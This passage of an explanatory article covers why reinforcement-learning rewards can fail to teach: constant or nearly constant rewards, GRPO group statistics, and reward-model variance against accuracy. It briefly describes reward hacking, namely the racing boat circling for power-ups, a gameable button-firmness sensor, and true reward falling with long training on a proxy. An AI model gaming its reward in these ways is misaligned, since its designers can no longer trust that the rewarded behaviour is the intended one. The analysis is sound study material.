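# Reward signals that carry no information in the range where a learner operates

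## How a learner meets its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. Engineers use it to train robots to walk and grasp, and language models to solve mathematics problems and follow instructions. In most of these cases nobody can write down a rule that measures exactly what the designers want, so they use a computable substitute. Much of the literature on these substitutes concerns learners that exploit their flaws, but a substitute can also fail by having no effect. It may separate good behaviour from bad over a wide range and still carry no information about the behaviour the learner produces. The learner then improves slowly, not at all, or for reasons unrelated to that reward.

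### The learning loop

A learner's policy is its rule for choosing what to do, and it assigns a probability to each available action or output. A robot's policy turns sensor readings into motor commands, and a language model's policy turns a prompt into text. A rollout is one attempt by the policy, from start to finish. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes the general learning loop. In each round, the learner picks a policy, runs it for one episode in an unknown environment, records the states, actions and rewards, and uses the record to pick the next policy. It receives no data about actions it did not take. Its own behaviour therefore determines what data it gets, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the dataset is fixed at the start.

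For language models, the number of rollouts per round is modest. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, reports that one model with 32 billion parameters was trained on 32 questions per step with 16 sampled answers to each, or 512 rollouts in all. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers to one question are correct, and that a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then 0.25. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the policy's average on the same question, so a correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong answer −0.25. The algorithm changes the model's parameters in a direction called the policy gradient, which makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. It then draws new rollouts from the altered policy. Only differences between rollouts enter this calculation,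 so a checker that gave 101 and 100 would produce the same advantages.

The checker is a proxy reward, a score used in training in place of the true reward, which measures what the designers want. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to make a language model safe and helpful. Because the true reward is unknown, people or another model compare pairs of outputs, and engineers fit a network, the reward model, to these preferences. They then train the language model against the reward model, hoping that raising the proxy reward also raises the true one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) counts even an answer key for mathematics as a proxy, because such checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer. It also notes that the unit tests used to score generated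 code never cover everything.

### The operating range

A proxy reward affects training only through the rollouts that it scores. In the standard loop these are on-policy, which means that they come from the policy now in training; data from anywhere else are off-policy. The operating range of a policy is the set of states or outputs that it visits often enough to appear in its training samples. What counts as often enough depends on the number of samples. If an output has probability p on each attempt, the chance that it turns up at least once in N independent attempts is

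1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is close to Np when Np is small. At p = 1/N the chance is about 63%. At a tenth of that probability it is about 10%, and at a hundredth about 1%. An output whose probability lies far below 1/N is therefore in practice absent from the update.

For a language model, p has to be the probability of a kind of output, such as all correct answers taken together, because any single long text has a minute probability. N is the number of attempts that the algorithm compares with one another. With DeepSeek's settings, N is 16, not 512, because the algorithm averages the answers to each question separately.

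The edge of the range is hard to locate from a limited number of rollouts. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026) followed questions on which a model had no success in its first 8 rollouts. By the 16th rollout, the model had succeeded on 19.31% of these questions. Only another 0.43% had a first success between the 16th and 24th rollouts, and none did between the 24th and 32nd. A run of failures therefore puts an upper limit on the success probability but doesn't show that it is zero, a point *REIN* (2026) also makes. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 17% after 16 failures in a row and about 0.6% after 512.

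One might blame the sampling alone, and suppose that a learner with exact knowledge of its expected reward would respond to rare outputs too. Shang and colleagues prove otherwise for a simplified class of policies (linear softmax policies with a single input). Take two reward functions that agree everywhere except on a set of outputs Z, and train the same initial policy on each, with exact gradients. The two resulting policies stay within a total variation distance ε of each other up to training time T, provided that the initial probability of Z is at most

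2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest disagreement between the two rewards on Z and B is the largest norm of an output's feature vector. The reason is that each output's contribution to the gradient carries a factor equal to its own probability. The bound tightens exponentially as T grows, however, so it covers a limited stretch of training and is no promise about an indefinite one.

*MInTRL* (2026) defines two thresholds on a correct rollout's likelihood under the policy. The first is the likelihood at which the rollout starts to appear in a finite number of samples. The second, which the paper assumes is lower, is the likelihood at which the policy can still learn from the rollout if someone supplies it. If that assumption holds, the policy could learn from correct rollouts whose likelihood falls between the two thresholds, even though they don't appear in its own samples.

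The range where a learner operates also determines which of a reward's distinctions affect its training. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared twenty released reasoning models, all trained on a reward for correct final answers, with the models from which their training started. An answer that runs past the length limit scores zero whatever it contains, so where the starting model often ran out of room, the rollouts differed first of all in whether they finished. In the four such cases, the reward worked largely as an incentive to fit the answer into the limit. The average gain on physics problems was 7.8 percentage points from finishing in time and 0.2 from being right more often once finished (2.1 on a fairer count that uses only problems both models finish). In the other sixteen cases, where the starting model nearly always finished, the corresponding gains were 0.2 and 3.2 points.

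### A ten-step lock

A small artificial task illustrates these quantities: a lock with ten steps, at each of which the learner chooses between a right action and a wrong one. A wrong action ends the episode with reward 0, and ten right actions in a row open the lock and earn reward 1. Foster and Rakhlin discuss this task, usually called the combination lock, for any number of steps H, and show that a learner which does not adapt its exploration needs on the order of 2^H episodes to make progress. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) analyses the same structure as a chain of states and likens it to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game notorious for giving learners almost no feedback at the start.

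The lock's reward specifies the goal correctly, since it ranks every success above every failure and the proxy matches the true reward. But a policy that acts at random opens the lock with probability (1/2)^10, or once in 1,024 attempts. Half of its attempts end at the first step and a quarter at the second. One in 32 gets through the first five steps, and it still earns 0 like the others unless it also gets through the last five. About one pair of attempts in 512 receives two different rewards. With 16 attempts per update, roughly one update in 64 contains a success.

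A more skilful policy on the same lock, with the same reward, is in a quite different position:

| Chance of the right action at each step | Chance of opening the lock | Chance that 16 attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 37% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 84% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 99.9% |

So whether the reward is informative depends on the policy. At 90%, practically every update contains both successes and failures to compare, while at 50% nearly every update contains only zero rewards.

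### Three ways to contribute nothing

In the range where a learner operates, a reward can be constant, vary without tracking the goal, or repeat information that another signal already supplies.

The lock under a random policy illustrates constancy. All sixteen rewards are 0, so their average is 0 and every advantage is 0 as well. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for language models in *Reuse your FLOPs*. On problems so hard that even 512 attempts rarely include a correct one, all the sampled answers typically fail and the estimated gradient is usually zero. Yang's own small training run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, is consistent with this, since reward raised a problem's solve rate only once the model had sampled a success on that problem. Constancy can also occur at the top of the scale. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes training a model for long research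 tasks. The rewards included one for correct formatting, which reached its maximum of 1.0 early on and contributed little signal after the warm-up phase.

Suppose the lock's designers respond to the constant zero rewards by adding a sensor that scores how firmly the learner presses the buttons. Rewards now differ between attempts, so advantages are no longer zero and the policy changes with every update. But firmness is unrelated to which button is right, so the chance of opening the lock stays the same. A reward model can have the same problem when a correlation that held in its fitting data disappears on the learner's own outputs. This is harder to notice than constant zero rewards because the rewards still vary and the policy still changes.

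A reward may also vary and track the goal but still add nothing because another reward already provides the same information. A second sensor that gives a reward of 1 whenever the lock opens would double every advantage without changing their proportions, much like a larger step size. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which trains a medical language model with several reward models at once, corrects for this duplication. It computes the correlations between the rewards in the current batch and multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + s), where s is the sum of that reward's absolute correlations with the others. Three format checkers that always agreed would each receive a weight of 1/3 and together count as one. Because the correlations come from the current batch, they measure redundancy only on the policy's present outputs, and two rewards that agree on those may well differ on others.

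It can be hard to tell which of these conditions is present in a working system. *DR Tulu* trained two copies of one checkpoint from step 650 to step 1300, one with a reward for citations and one without. The average over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it, and the paper attributes the gains to a separate rubric-based reward. The citation reward apparently added nothing to these scores in that phase. The comparison doesn't show whether the citation reward had stopped varying, had stopped tracking quality, or merely duplicated the rubrics.

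### The contrast with reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward, or while lowering it. A familiar example is the boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. The proxy strongly affects the boat's behaviour, but in the wrong direction. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable, relative to a set of policies, if one policy in the set has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. A constant reward is therefore never hackable, since it ranks no policy above any other. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial and set it aside as relatively uninteresting, which is reasonable for their purposes.

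Their example of a cleaning robot shows that a proxy reward can be safe from hacking and still omit part of the task. The owner values a clean attic, a clean bedroom and a clean kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom allows no such reversal, so it is not hackable, but it gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen.

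The firmness sensor on the lock is a borderline case. If its readings are noise that the policy cannot influence, the policy drifts. If the policy can learn to press harder, the proxy reward will rise while the lock stays shut, which is reward hacking in the sense just given. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) might not count this as hacking, because it requires the reward to be a reasonable proxy to begin with.

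An inert reward is a problem for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, because it is hard to detect. The rule looks sensible in the code. A benchmark may seem to confirm it, because developers mostly grade reward models by accuracy, the share of output pairs ranked correctly, on off-policy outputs. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, a reward model fitted only to off-policy pairs ranked 76% of such pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs from the policy it was about to train, where guessing would give 50%. The trained policy's behaviour may look right too. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, examined policies in small environments with formally stated rules and found that a policy can satisfy a rule because it never enters the situation the rule covers, because the environment ensures the rule is met whatever the policy does, or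 because the ordinary task reward already produces the same behaviour. In each case the policy passes the test although the rule had no part in forming it, so passing is poor evidence of how the policy would behave in situations where only the rule would have made a difference.

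## Why a constant reward produces no learning

A short identity explains why a policy learns nothing from a constant reward, such as the sixteen zeros that a random policy usually earns on the ten-step lock. The identity also applies to nearly constant rewards and shows which changes to a reward function can affect training.

### The policy gradient as a covariance

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to an output y in some fixed situation, and r(y) for the reward. The expected reward is J = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over all possible outputs. The parameters affect π but not r, so differentiating with respect to them gives

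∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) g(y) = E[r(y) g(y)], with g(y) = ∇ log π(y).

The middle step uses ∇π = π ∇ log π. The vector g(y) points in the direction in which the log-probability of y rises fastest, and E is an average over the policy's own outputs.

The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. Their gradients therefore sum to zero, which means that the average of g is zero. Subtracting E[r] E[g] changes nothing, and what remains is a covariance:

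∇J = E[r g] − E[r] E[g] = Cov(r, g).

Razin and colleagues use both steps in their proofs. The reward moves the policy only to the extent it covaries with g over the outputs the policy produces. A constant reward has zero covariance with g, so it does not move the policy.

For rewards that vary a little, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality supplies a limit, because a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. Applied along the direction of the gradient, it gives

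‖∇J‖ ≤ SD(r) · √λ,

where λ is the largest variance that g has in any direction. The factor √λ depends on the policy alone. If the standard deviation of the reward shrinks to zero, so does the gradient, however far the policy is from the best achievable reward. The gap between the two sides depends on how strongly r and g correlate. *AWPO* (2025), which deals with training language models to use tools, works with the same expression and relates the size of the gradient to such a correlation.

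For the lock, one can compute both the length of the gradient and its bound. Suppose each of the ten steps has its own parameter, the log-odds of the right action. If the chance of the right action is 50% at every step, the gradient has length 0.0015 and the bound is 0.016. At 90%, the gradient has length 0.11 and the bound is 0.14. The better policy gets a gradient about 71 times as large from the same reward. For the random policy, the bound is about ten times the gradient's length, so although a small spread of rewards guarantees a small gradient, the gradient can also be small when the spread is large.

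When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the identity takes an exact form:

∇J = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋),

where p is the chance of success, and g₊ and g₋ are the averages of g over successes and over failures. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001.

### Changes that leave the update as it was

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, since Cov(r + c, g) = Cov(r, g). This holds even if c differs between prompts, so a reward model whose scores are too high on some questions and too low on others, by a fixed amount per question, produces the same expected gradient as a well-calibrated one.

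For a constant reward to produce no learning, it must be added once per rollout, not at every step. Attempts at the lock differ in length, so a bonus of 0.1 per step would give 1.0 to an attempt that lasts ten steps but 0.1 to one that ends at the first, and the learner can respond to that difference. Even when the constant is added once per rollout, it can add noise to sampled gradients. If an algorithm multiplies raw rewards by g without subtracting an average, adding 100 to every reward leaves the expected gradient correct but makes individual estimates much noisier.

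Changes to the reward on outputs that never appear have no effect either. From N rollouts y₁ to y_N, the learner estimates the gradient as

(1/N) Σ (r(yᵢ) − r̄) g(yᵢ),

where r̄ is the average of the N rewards. Only the rewards of sampled outputs occur in this formula. Suppose that two training runs start from the same policy with the same random seed, and that their reward functions differ only on a set of outputs with total probability q. The runs make identical updates until they sample an output from that set. If q stays about the same, they are still identical after M rollouts with probability (1 − q)^M. For q of one in a million and 100,000 rollouts, that is 90%.

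This argument doesn't depend on the size of the difference in reward. Raising the reward for opening the lock from 1 to 1,000 multiplies the expected gradient by 1,000, but a random policy still receives sixteen zeros in about 98% of its updates. The larger reward would matter with exact gradients, which is why the bound by Shang and colleagues includes both the size of the disagreement and the probability of the outputs where it occurs.

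The parameters can still change when the reward is constant. Language-model training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the reward stops varying partway through training, this penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

### Groups of rollouts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, compares rollouts separately for each question. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The policy produces a group of n independent rollouts for a question, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the difference by the sum of the group's standard deviation and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It uses the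 result, instead of the plain difference, as the rollout's advantage.

If k of the n rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(n − k)), ignoring the tiny constant. With n = 8 and a single success, these are +2.65 and −0.38. With four successes they are +1 and −1. With seven successes, the lone failure gets −2.65. The division gives a rare outcome extra weight, but it has no effect when all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, because every numerator is then zero. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradient for a group of failures and confirms that it is exactly zero.

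Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the scale of the reward irrelevant, so multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves the advantages unchanged. Two rollouts with rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 receive advantages of about −1 and +1, just as they would with rewards of 0 and 1. Under GRPO, a nearly constant reward model therefore produces an update of ordinary size rather than a small one, based on differences that may be mostly noise.

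With a right-or-wrong checker there are no such tiny differences, and everything depends on whether a group is mixed, meaning that it contains both successes and failures. If the chance of success is p for each rollout, all n succeed with probability p^n and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of success p | Mixed groups, n = 8 | Mixed groups, n = 16 | Mixed groups, n = 64 |
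|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

At a success rate of p = 0.001 and a group size of n = 8, the learner needs an average of about 125 groups, or 1,000 rollouts, to get one it can learn from. At p = 0.99, it needs about 13 groups. The formula applies to one question at a time, so the average success rate over a batch can be misleading. If the policy always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%, but no group contains both successes and failures.

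Kim and colleagues tested training near the top of the range. They sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 mathematics questions from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and kept the 2,147 questions that it answered correctly 121 to 127 times. They then trained the model on these questions with 16 rollouts per question. By the formula, 12% to 59% of the groups should be mixed at the start, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 40.6% to 40.7%. This is partly because the factor p(1 − p) is only between 0.008 and 0.05 for these questions.

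The researchers next let the model start partway through one of its own wrong answers, at a point from which it still reached the right answer about half the time. Accuracy reached 44.5% with the same questions and answer key. Target recovery rates of 25% and 75% gave 44.2% and 43.9%, which fits the theory reasonably well, because the reward variance, p(1 − p), is still 0.19 at those rates. The comparison does not isolate reward variance, since a model that practises recovering from mistakes may learn something it wouldn't learn by starting from scratch. But training on an equal number of new questions, which the model solved from scratch about half the time, gave a similar 44.0%.

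A learner can also make its reward constant through its own behaviour. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on mazes where reaching the goal earned 1, retreating to a safe square that was easy to reach earned 0.4, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. They used GRPO and a related algorithm, RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Under both, the network soon retreated every time, so all its rollouts earned 0.4 and the higher reward for the goal no longer had any influence.

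The result depended heavily on the value of the safe square. Under RLOO, the retreat rate fell towards zero at a value of 0.1. At 0.2, some successes remained but progress soon stalled, and every tested value from 0.3 upwards led to constant retreat. Arora and colleagues prove that when one outcome has nearly all the probability, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the probability left for the others.

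Their remedy is a different objective. Where c is the value of the safe outcome, the policy maximises

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error).

The gradient of log P(success) is the gradient of P(success) divided by P(success), so the exact gradient no longer vanishes when success is rare. But the algorithm uses samples and still subtracts the group's average, so a group of identical outcomes contributes nothing. The new objective gives more weight to rare successes that appear in a group, which can stop them from becoming rarer. Once they are much rarer than one per group, most updates include no successes.

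### How slowly a nearly constant reward teaches

In work that preceded their study of reward models as teachers, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound specifically for language models. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient on a single prompt is at most

6 L K · SD(r)^(2/3),

where L is the length of the output in tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes) and K measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The exponent 2/3 comes from their method of proof, which treats outputs with rewards near the average separately from the rest. The covariance argument gives an exponent of 1, which is a tighter limit when the standard deviation is small.

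A similar theorem holds for PPO, for years the standard algorithm for this kind of training. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve the problem. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with nearly constant rewards still contribute next to nothing compared with the others. In three of the seven datasets of GRUE, a benchmark for text generation, many prompts had rewards that were nearly constant and well below the maximum under the starting model. Reinforcement learning had only a limited effect on these rewards.

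A small gradient at the start does not by itself imply slow learning, because the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. The later paper by Razin and colleagues rules this out. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Let V be the reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The proof shows that V grows at a rate of at most 24L²K² · V^(4/3), so a variance that starts low stays low for some time, and so does the gradient. It follows that the time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a given amount is at least

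constant × V₀^(−1/3),

where V₀ is the variance under the initial policy. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the proxy used in training. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer.

This bound describes how training time scales, but it is of little use for predicting an actual training time. Its constant contains a factor of 1/(8L²K²), and L² alone is about 262,000 for outputs of 512 tokens, so the guaranteed minimum time is tiny. For a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every output, the minimum grows faster as V₀ shrinks, scaling as V₀^(−1/2).

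The theorem implies that accuracy, which developers use to grade reward models, does not determine how quickly a policy learns. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks outputs, whereas variance depends on how far apart their rewards are. Razin and colleagues prove, for tabular policies, that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly, because its rewards can all lie in a narrow interval. They also construct a reward model that gives a high reward to one good output and ranks nearly all pairs of the other outputs wrongly. With this second model, the true reward rises by the desired amount in a time on the order of 1/π₀, where π₀ is the initial probability of the good output.

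According to a remark in their proof, the reward model need only be flat on the outputs that the starting policy is likely to produce. Such a model can still use the full reward scale, so a change of units would not fix it. Take four outputs with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and true rewards 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A reward model that gives them 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 1 ranks all of them correctly and uses the full scale. Under this policy, the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.20, and the reward model has one of 0.01. Almost all of that 0.01 comes from the fourth output, which appears once in 10,000 rollouts. Without it, the standard deviation is below 0.001.

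Accuracy matters more in best-of-N, which does not train the policy. The model samples N outputs, and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, because a reward difference of 0.001 is enough to pick the right output.

Their third theorem shows that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Suppose outputs A and B are both good, but one reward model gives a high reward only to A and another only to B. A policy that often produces A and hardly ever B learns quickly from the first reward model but can take arbitrarily long to learn from the second. For a policy that often produces B and hardly ever A, the order is reversed. This holds even if both policies start with the same expected true reward.

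### An experiment with seven rewards

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters that had first been trained on example answers. Collecting human judgements for every policy would have been expensive, so they used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They used 80% of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, to train reward models and the rest to train the policy.

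Five reward models differed only in their training pairs. The pairs came from the policy itself for a share of the prompts, ranging from all to none, and from the original dataset for the rest. A sixth reward model was the true reward multiplied by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts, which kept every ranking intact but made the rewards on those prompts almost constant. The seventh was the unmodified true reward. The researchers put all seven on a common scale, then trained the policy on each with RLOO for six epochs, with three runs per reward.

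| Reward used in training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Reward model, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, flattened on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
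| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened reward was perfectly accurate, but it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The corresponding correlations were −0.93 and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy, and −0.76 and −0.28 for on-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain in true reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

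These rank correlations call for caution because their reported values imply that they rest on only six reward models. The flattened one is an extreme case that lowers the correlations for accuracy, and the paper notes that accuracy need not correlate negatively with improvement in other collections of reward models. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy fall together from the first row of the table to the fifth, so these five can't be used to separate their effects. The evidence that variance matters independently of accuracy comes mainly from the flattened reward and the true reward.

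Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, with different initial training, with another stand-in for the true reward and with another way of putting rewards on a common scale. In these replications, the correlation between variance and the gain in the proxy reward used for training stayed between 0.66 and 0.94, but the correlation with the gain in true reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. The weaker correlation is unsurprising given the covariance identity. To a first approximation, a small step along the proxy's gradient changes the true reward by the step size times the inner product of the proxy's gradient and the true reward's gradient. The proxy's variance limits the length of its gradient but doesn't affect the angle between the two gradients.

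In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The true reward had a lower variance than any of the five trained reward models, and high variance helped the policy move quickly. Accuracy became more important the further the policy moved. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner, and in some cases it fell because of reward hacking. Training on accurate rewards also typically reached a given level of true reward with less change to the policy.

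Multiplying all rewards by a constant to raise their variance did not alter the trends in preliminary runs, and Razin and colleagues point out that it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so it would largely cancel the factor of 0.001 in the flattened reward. The demonstration with that reward therefore depends on using an algorithm like RLOO. Rescaling also does not help with an output that the policy never samples.

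A further experiment paired four publicly available reward models with several starting policies. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy. For one version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, a reward model that scored only 74.5 on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, did better than two that scored 88.4 and 90.9. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the reward model that scored 90.9 did best. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance and produced the largest gain in its own reward for every policy, but it never produced the largest gain in true reward.

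### Learners with other sources of information

The identity describes a learner whose only information about the reward comes from its current rollouts. Even such a learner can improve on a question where its reward is constant. All questions share the same network, so training on others can raise the chance of success on this one until its groups contain both successes and failures. This is why the general theorem on learning time uses the variance averaged over all training prompts.

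A group of answers with identical rewards may also contain information that the gradient doesn't use. If eight answers to a mathematics question are all wrong, for example, those answers can be ruled out. When every rollout fails, Tang and colleagues' method lists the wrong answers in the prompt, asks the model to avoid them and samples again. Correct answers from the second round replace some of the failures, so the group's rewards are no longer identical. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the method scored about 5 percentage points higher than plain GRPO, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

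The model produced the new answers with a hint and has to learn to produce them without one, so they are off-policy data. The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by a ratio w, which is the token's probability under the current policy without the hint divided by its probability when the model sampled it. If the current policy hardly ever produces the answer, w is tiny for some of its tokens, and the correction largely removes the benefit of supplying the answer. Tang and colleagues therefore follow earlier work and replace w with w/(w + γ), where γ is a small constant. With γ = 0.1, a token with w = 0.01 has about eight times as much influence on the gradient as under the standard correction.

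A replay buffer, which stores past rollouts, lets a learner reuse old successes. One lucky opening of the lock can enter hundreds of updates, even if the current policy never repeats it. *DGRO* (2025) proves a bound for language models that learn from rollouts of an older policy. The bound has the same form as the one by Razin, Zhou and colleagues, but it uses the reward variance under the policy that supplied the samples. The reward therefore has to vary within the data used for the update, and a buffer that contains only failures is no more useful than a fresh group of failures.

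Demonstrations also avoid the problem, because the gradient in supervised training on a correct output y is g(y) itself, without the factor of π(y) that multiplies it in the policy gradient. For a random policy on the lock, one demonstration gives each step's parameter a gradient of 0.5. The expected policy gradient is about 0.0005, smaller by a factor of 1,024, because a random policy succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. Razin, Zhou and colleagues found that a short supervised phase helped where higher learning rates, more random sampling and bonuses for varied output did not. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after demonstrations for 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward that it reached after demonstrations for all of them.

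A value function, a network that predicts future reward from the current state, can sometimes add information even when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. Some algorithms subtract its prediction where GRPO subtracts the group's average, so eight identical successes can have nonzero advantages. In expectation this alone adds nothing, because g still averages to zero when multiplied by any constant. The value function adds information if it has learned from other states or earlier attempts that some intermediate positions are promising. On the lock, a network trained on a few openings may assign a high value to reaching the eighth step, so an attempt that fails at the ninth counts as better than one that fails at the first. If every reward so far has been zero, the network has no successes to generalise from.

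A planner that can query the reward function can evaluate sequences its policy would practically never try. For the lock, it can score all 1,024 sequences and pick the one that scores 1. Its operating range is the set of candidates it evaluates, which for long outputs is again a tiny fraction of all possible outputs.

A language model can also find out what earns reward by reading a description of it. If the prompt or earlier training data describes the marking scheme, the model may produce the rewarded behaviour on its first attempt. In their mathematics experiments, Arora and colleagues added a sentence to each problem that indicated how strongly the reward favoured caution. For the most cautious setting, the sentence included the instruction to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". A model that can act on such a sentence may start with groups of mixed rewards on a task where all its rewards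 would otherwise have been the same.

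## When the reward varies but no longer tracks the goal

A reward can change a policy without improving it. A reward model may rank outputs well across everything a language model might write, yet rank sixteen answers to one prompt little better than chance. This can happen even if the reward model has not got worse, because its usual errors can outweigh the differences between answers of similar quality.

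### Restriction of range

Statisticians know this effect from entrance examinations and call it restriction of range. *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter on correcting correlations, gives an example with people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. The two scores correlate at 0.66 across the whole sample, but at only 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT.

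A formula by the psychologist Thorndike estimates the correlation R in a full population from the correlation r in a selected part of it. R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* gives it as

R = (rS/s) / √(1 − r² + r²S²/s²),

where S and s are the standard deviations of the variable used for selection, in the full population and in the selected part. To predict what remains of a reward's correlation inside a narrow slice, one needs the reverse calculation. With u = s/S, it is

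r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²).

In the SAT example, u is 0.51 and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41, close to the observed 0.43.

Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.8 with true quality over a wide range of outputs. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the score is 0.8 times the quality plus an error with a variance of 0.36. If a policy's outputs have only a quarter of the original standard deviation in quality, the variance in score due to quality falls from 0.64 to 0.04, while the error variance stays at 0.36. Quality then accounts for a tenth of the total variance, and the correlation is √0.1, or about 0.32. For normally distributed scores, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so it falls from 80% to 60%. Razin and colleagues found a gap of similar size between off-policy and on-policy pairs, though their reward model had also been fitted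 to off-policy pairs.

In *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) state that the formula assumes a linear relationship between the variables and equally large errors at every level. Reward models can violate both assumptions. If the scores flatten out among good outputs, the correlation there is lower than the formula predicts. If engineers have refitted the reward model to recent outputs of the policy, its errors may be smaller in that region, which makes the correlation higher than predicted. The formula also covers only direct selection on one of the two correlated variables. Pfaffel and colleagues give a separate formula for indirect selection, where cases are selected on a third variable. Training can narrow the range in either way, because it favours outputs with high scores and also makes outputs more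 alike in length, style and method.

For an admissions office, the weaker correlation among admitted candidates is misleading. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it orders the candidates who got in. The examination was meant to separate those candidates from everyone else. A learner, however, compares only outputs from its own operating range, so the correlation within that range is the one that matters for its next update. Anyone who relies on the correlation across the full range will overestimate how well the reward tracks the goal where the learner operates.

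Taking a slice of a population reduces a correlation, but dropping the middle and keeping both ends can exaggerate it, because the spread increases. In an example from *Direct Selection*, u is then 1.26, which would raise a correlation of 0.8 to 0.86. A test set that pairs clearly good outputs with clearly bad ones also leaves out the middle, so a policy that produces neither kind gets less help from the reward model than the test results suggest.

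Best-of-N sampling shows how much the loss can matter. According to *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), this method raises the average true reward by about

ρ · σ · c · √(ln N),

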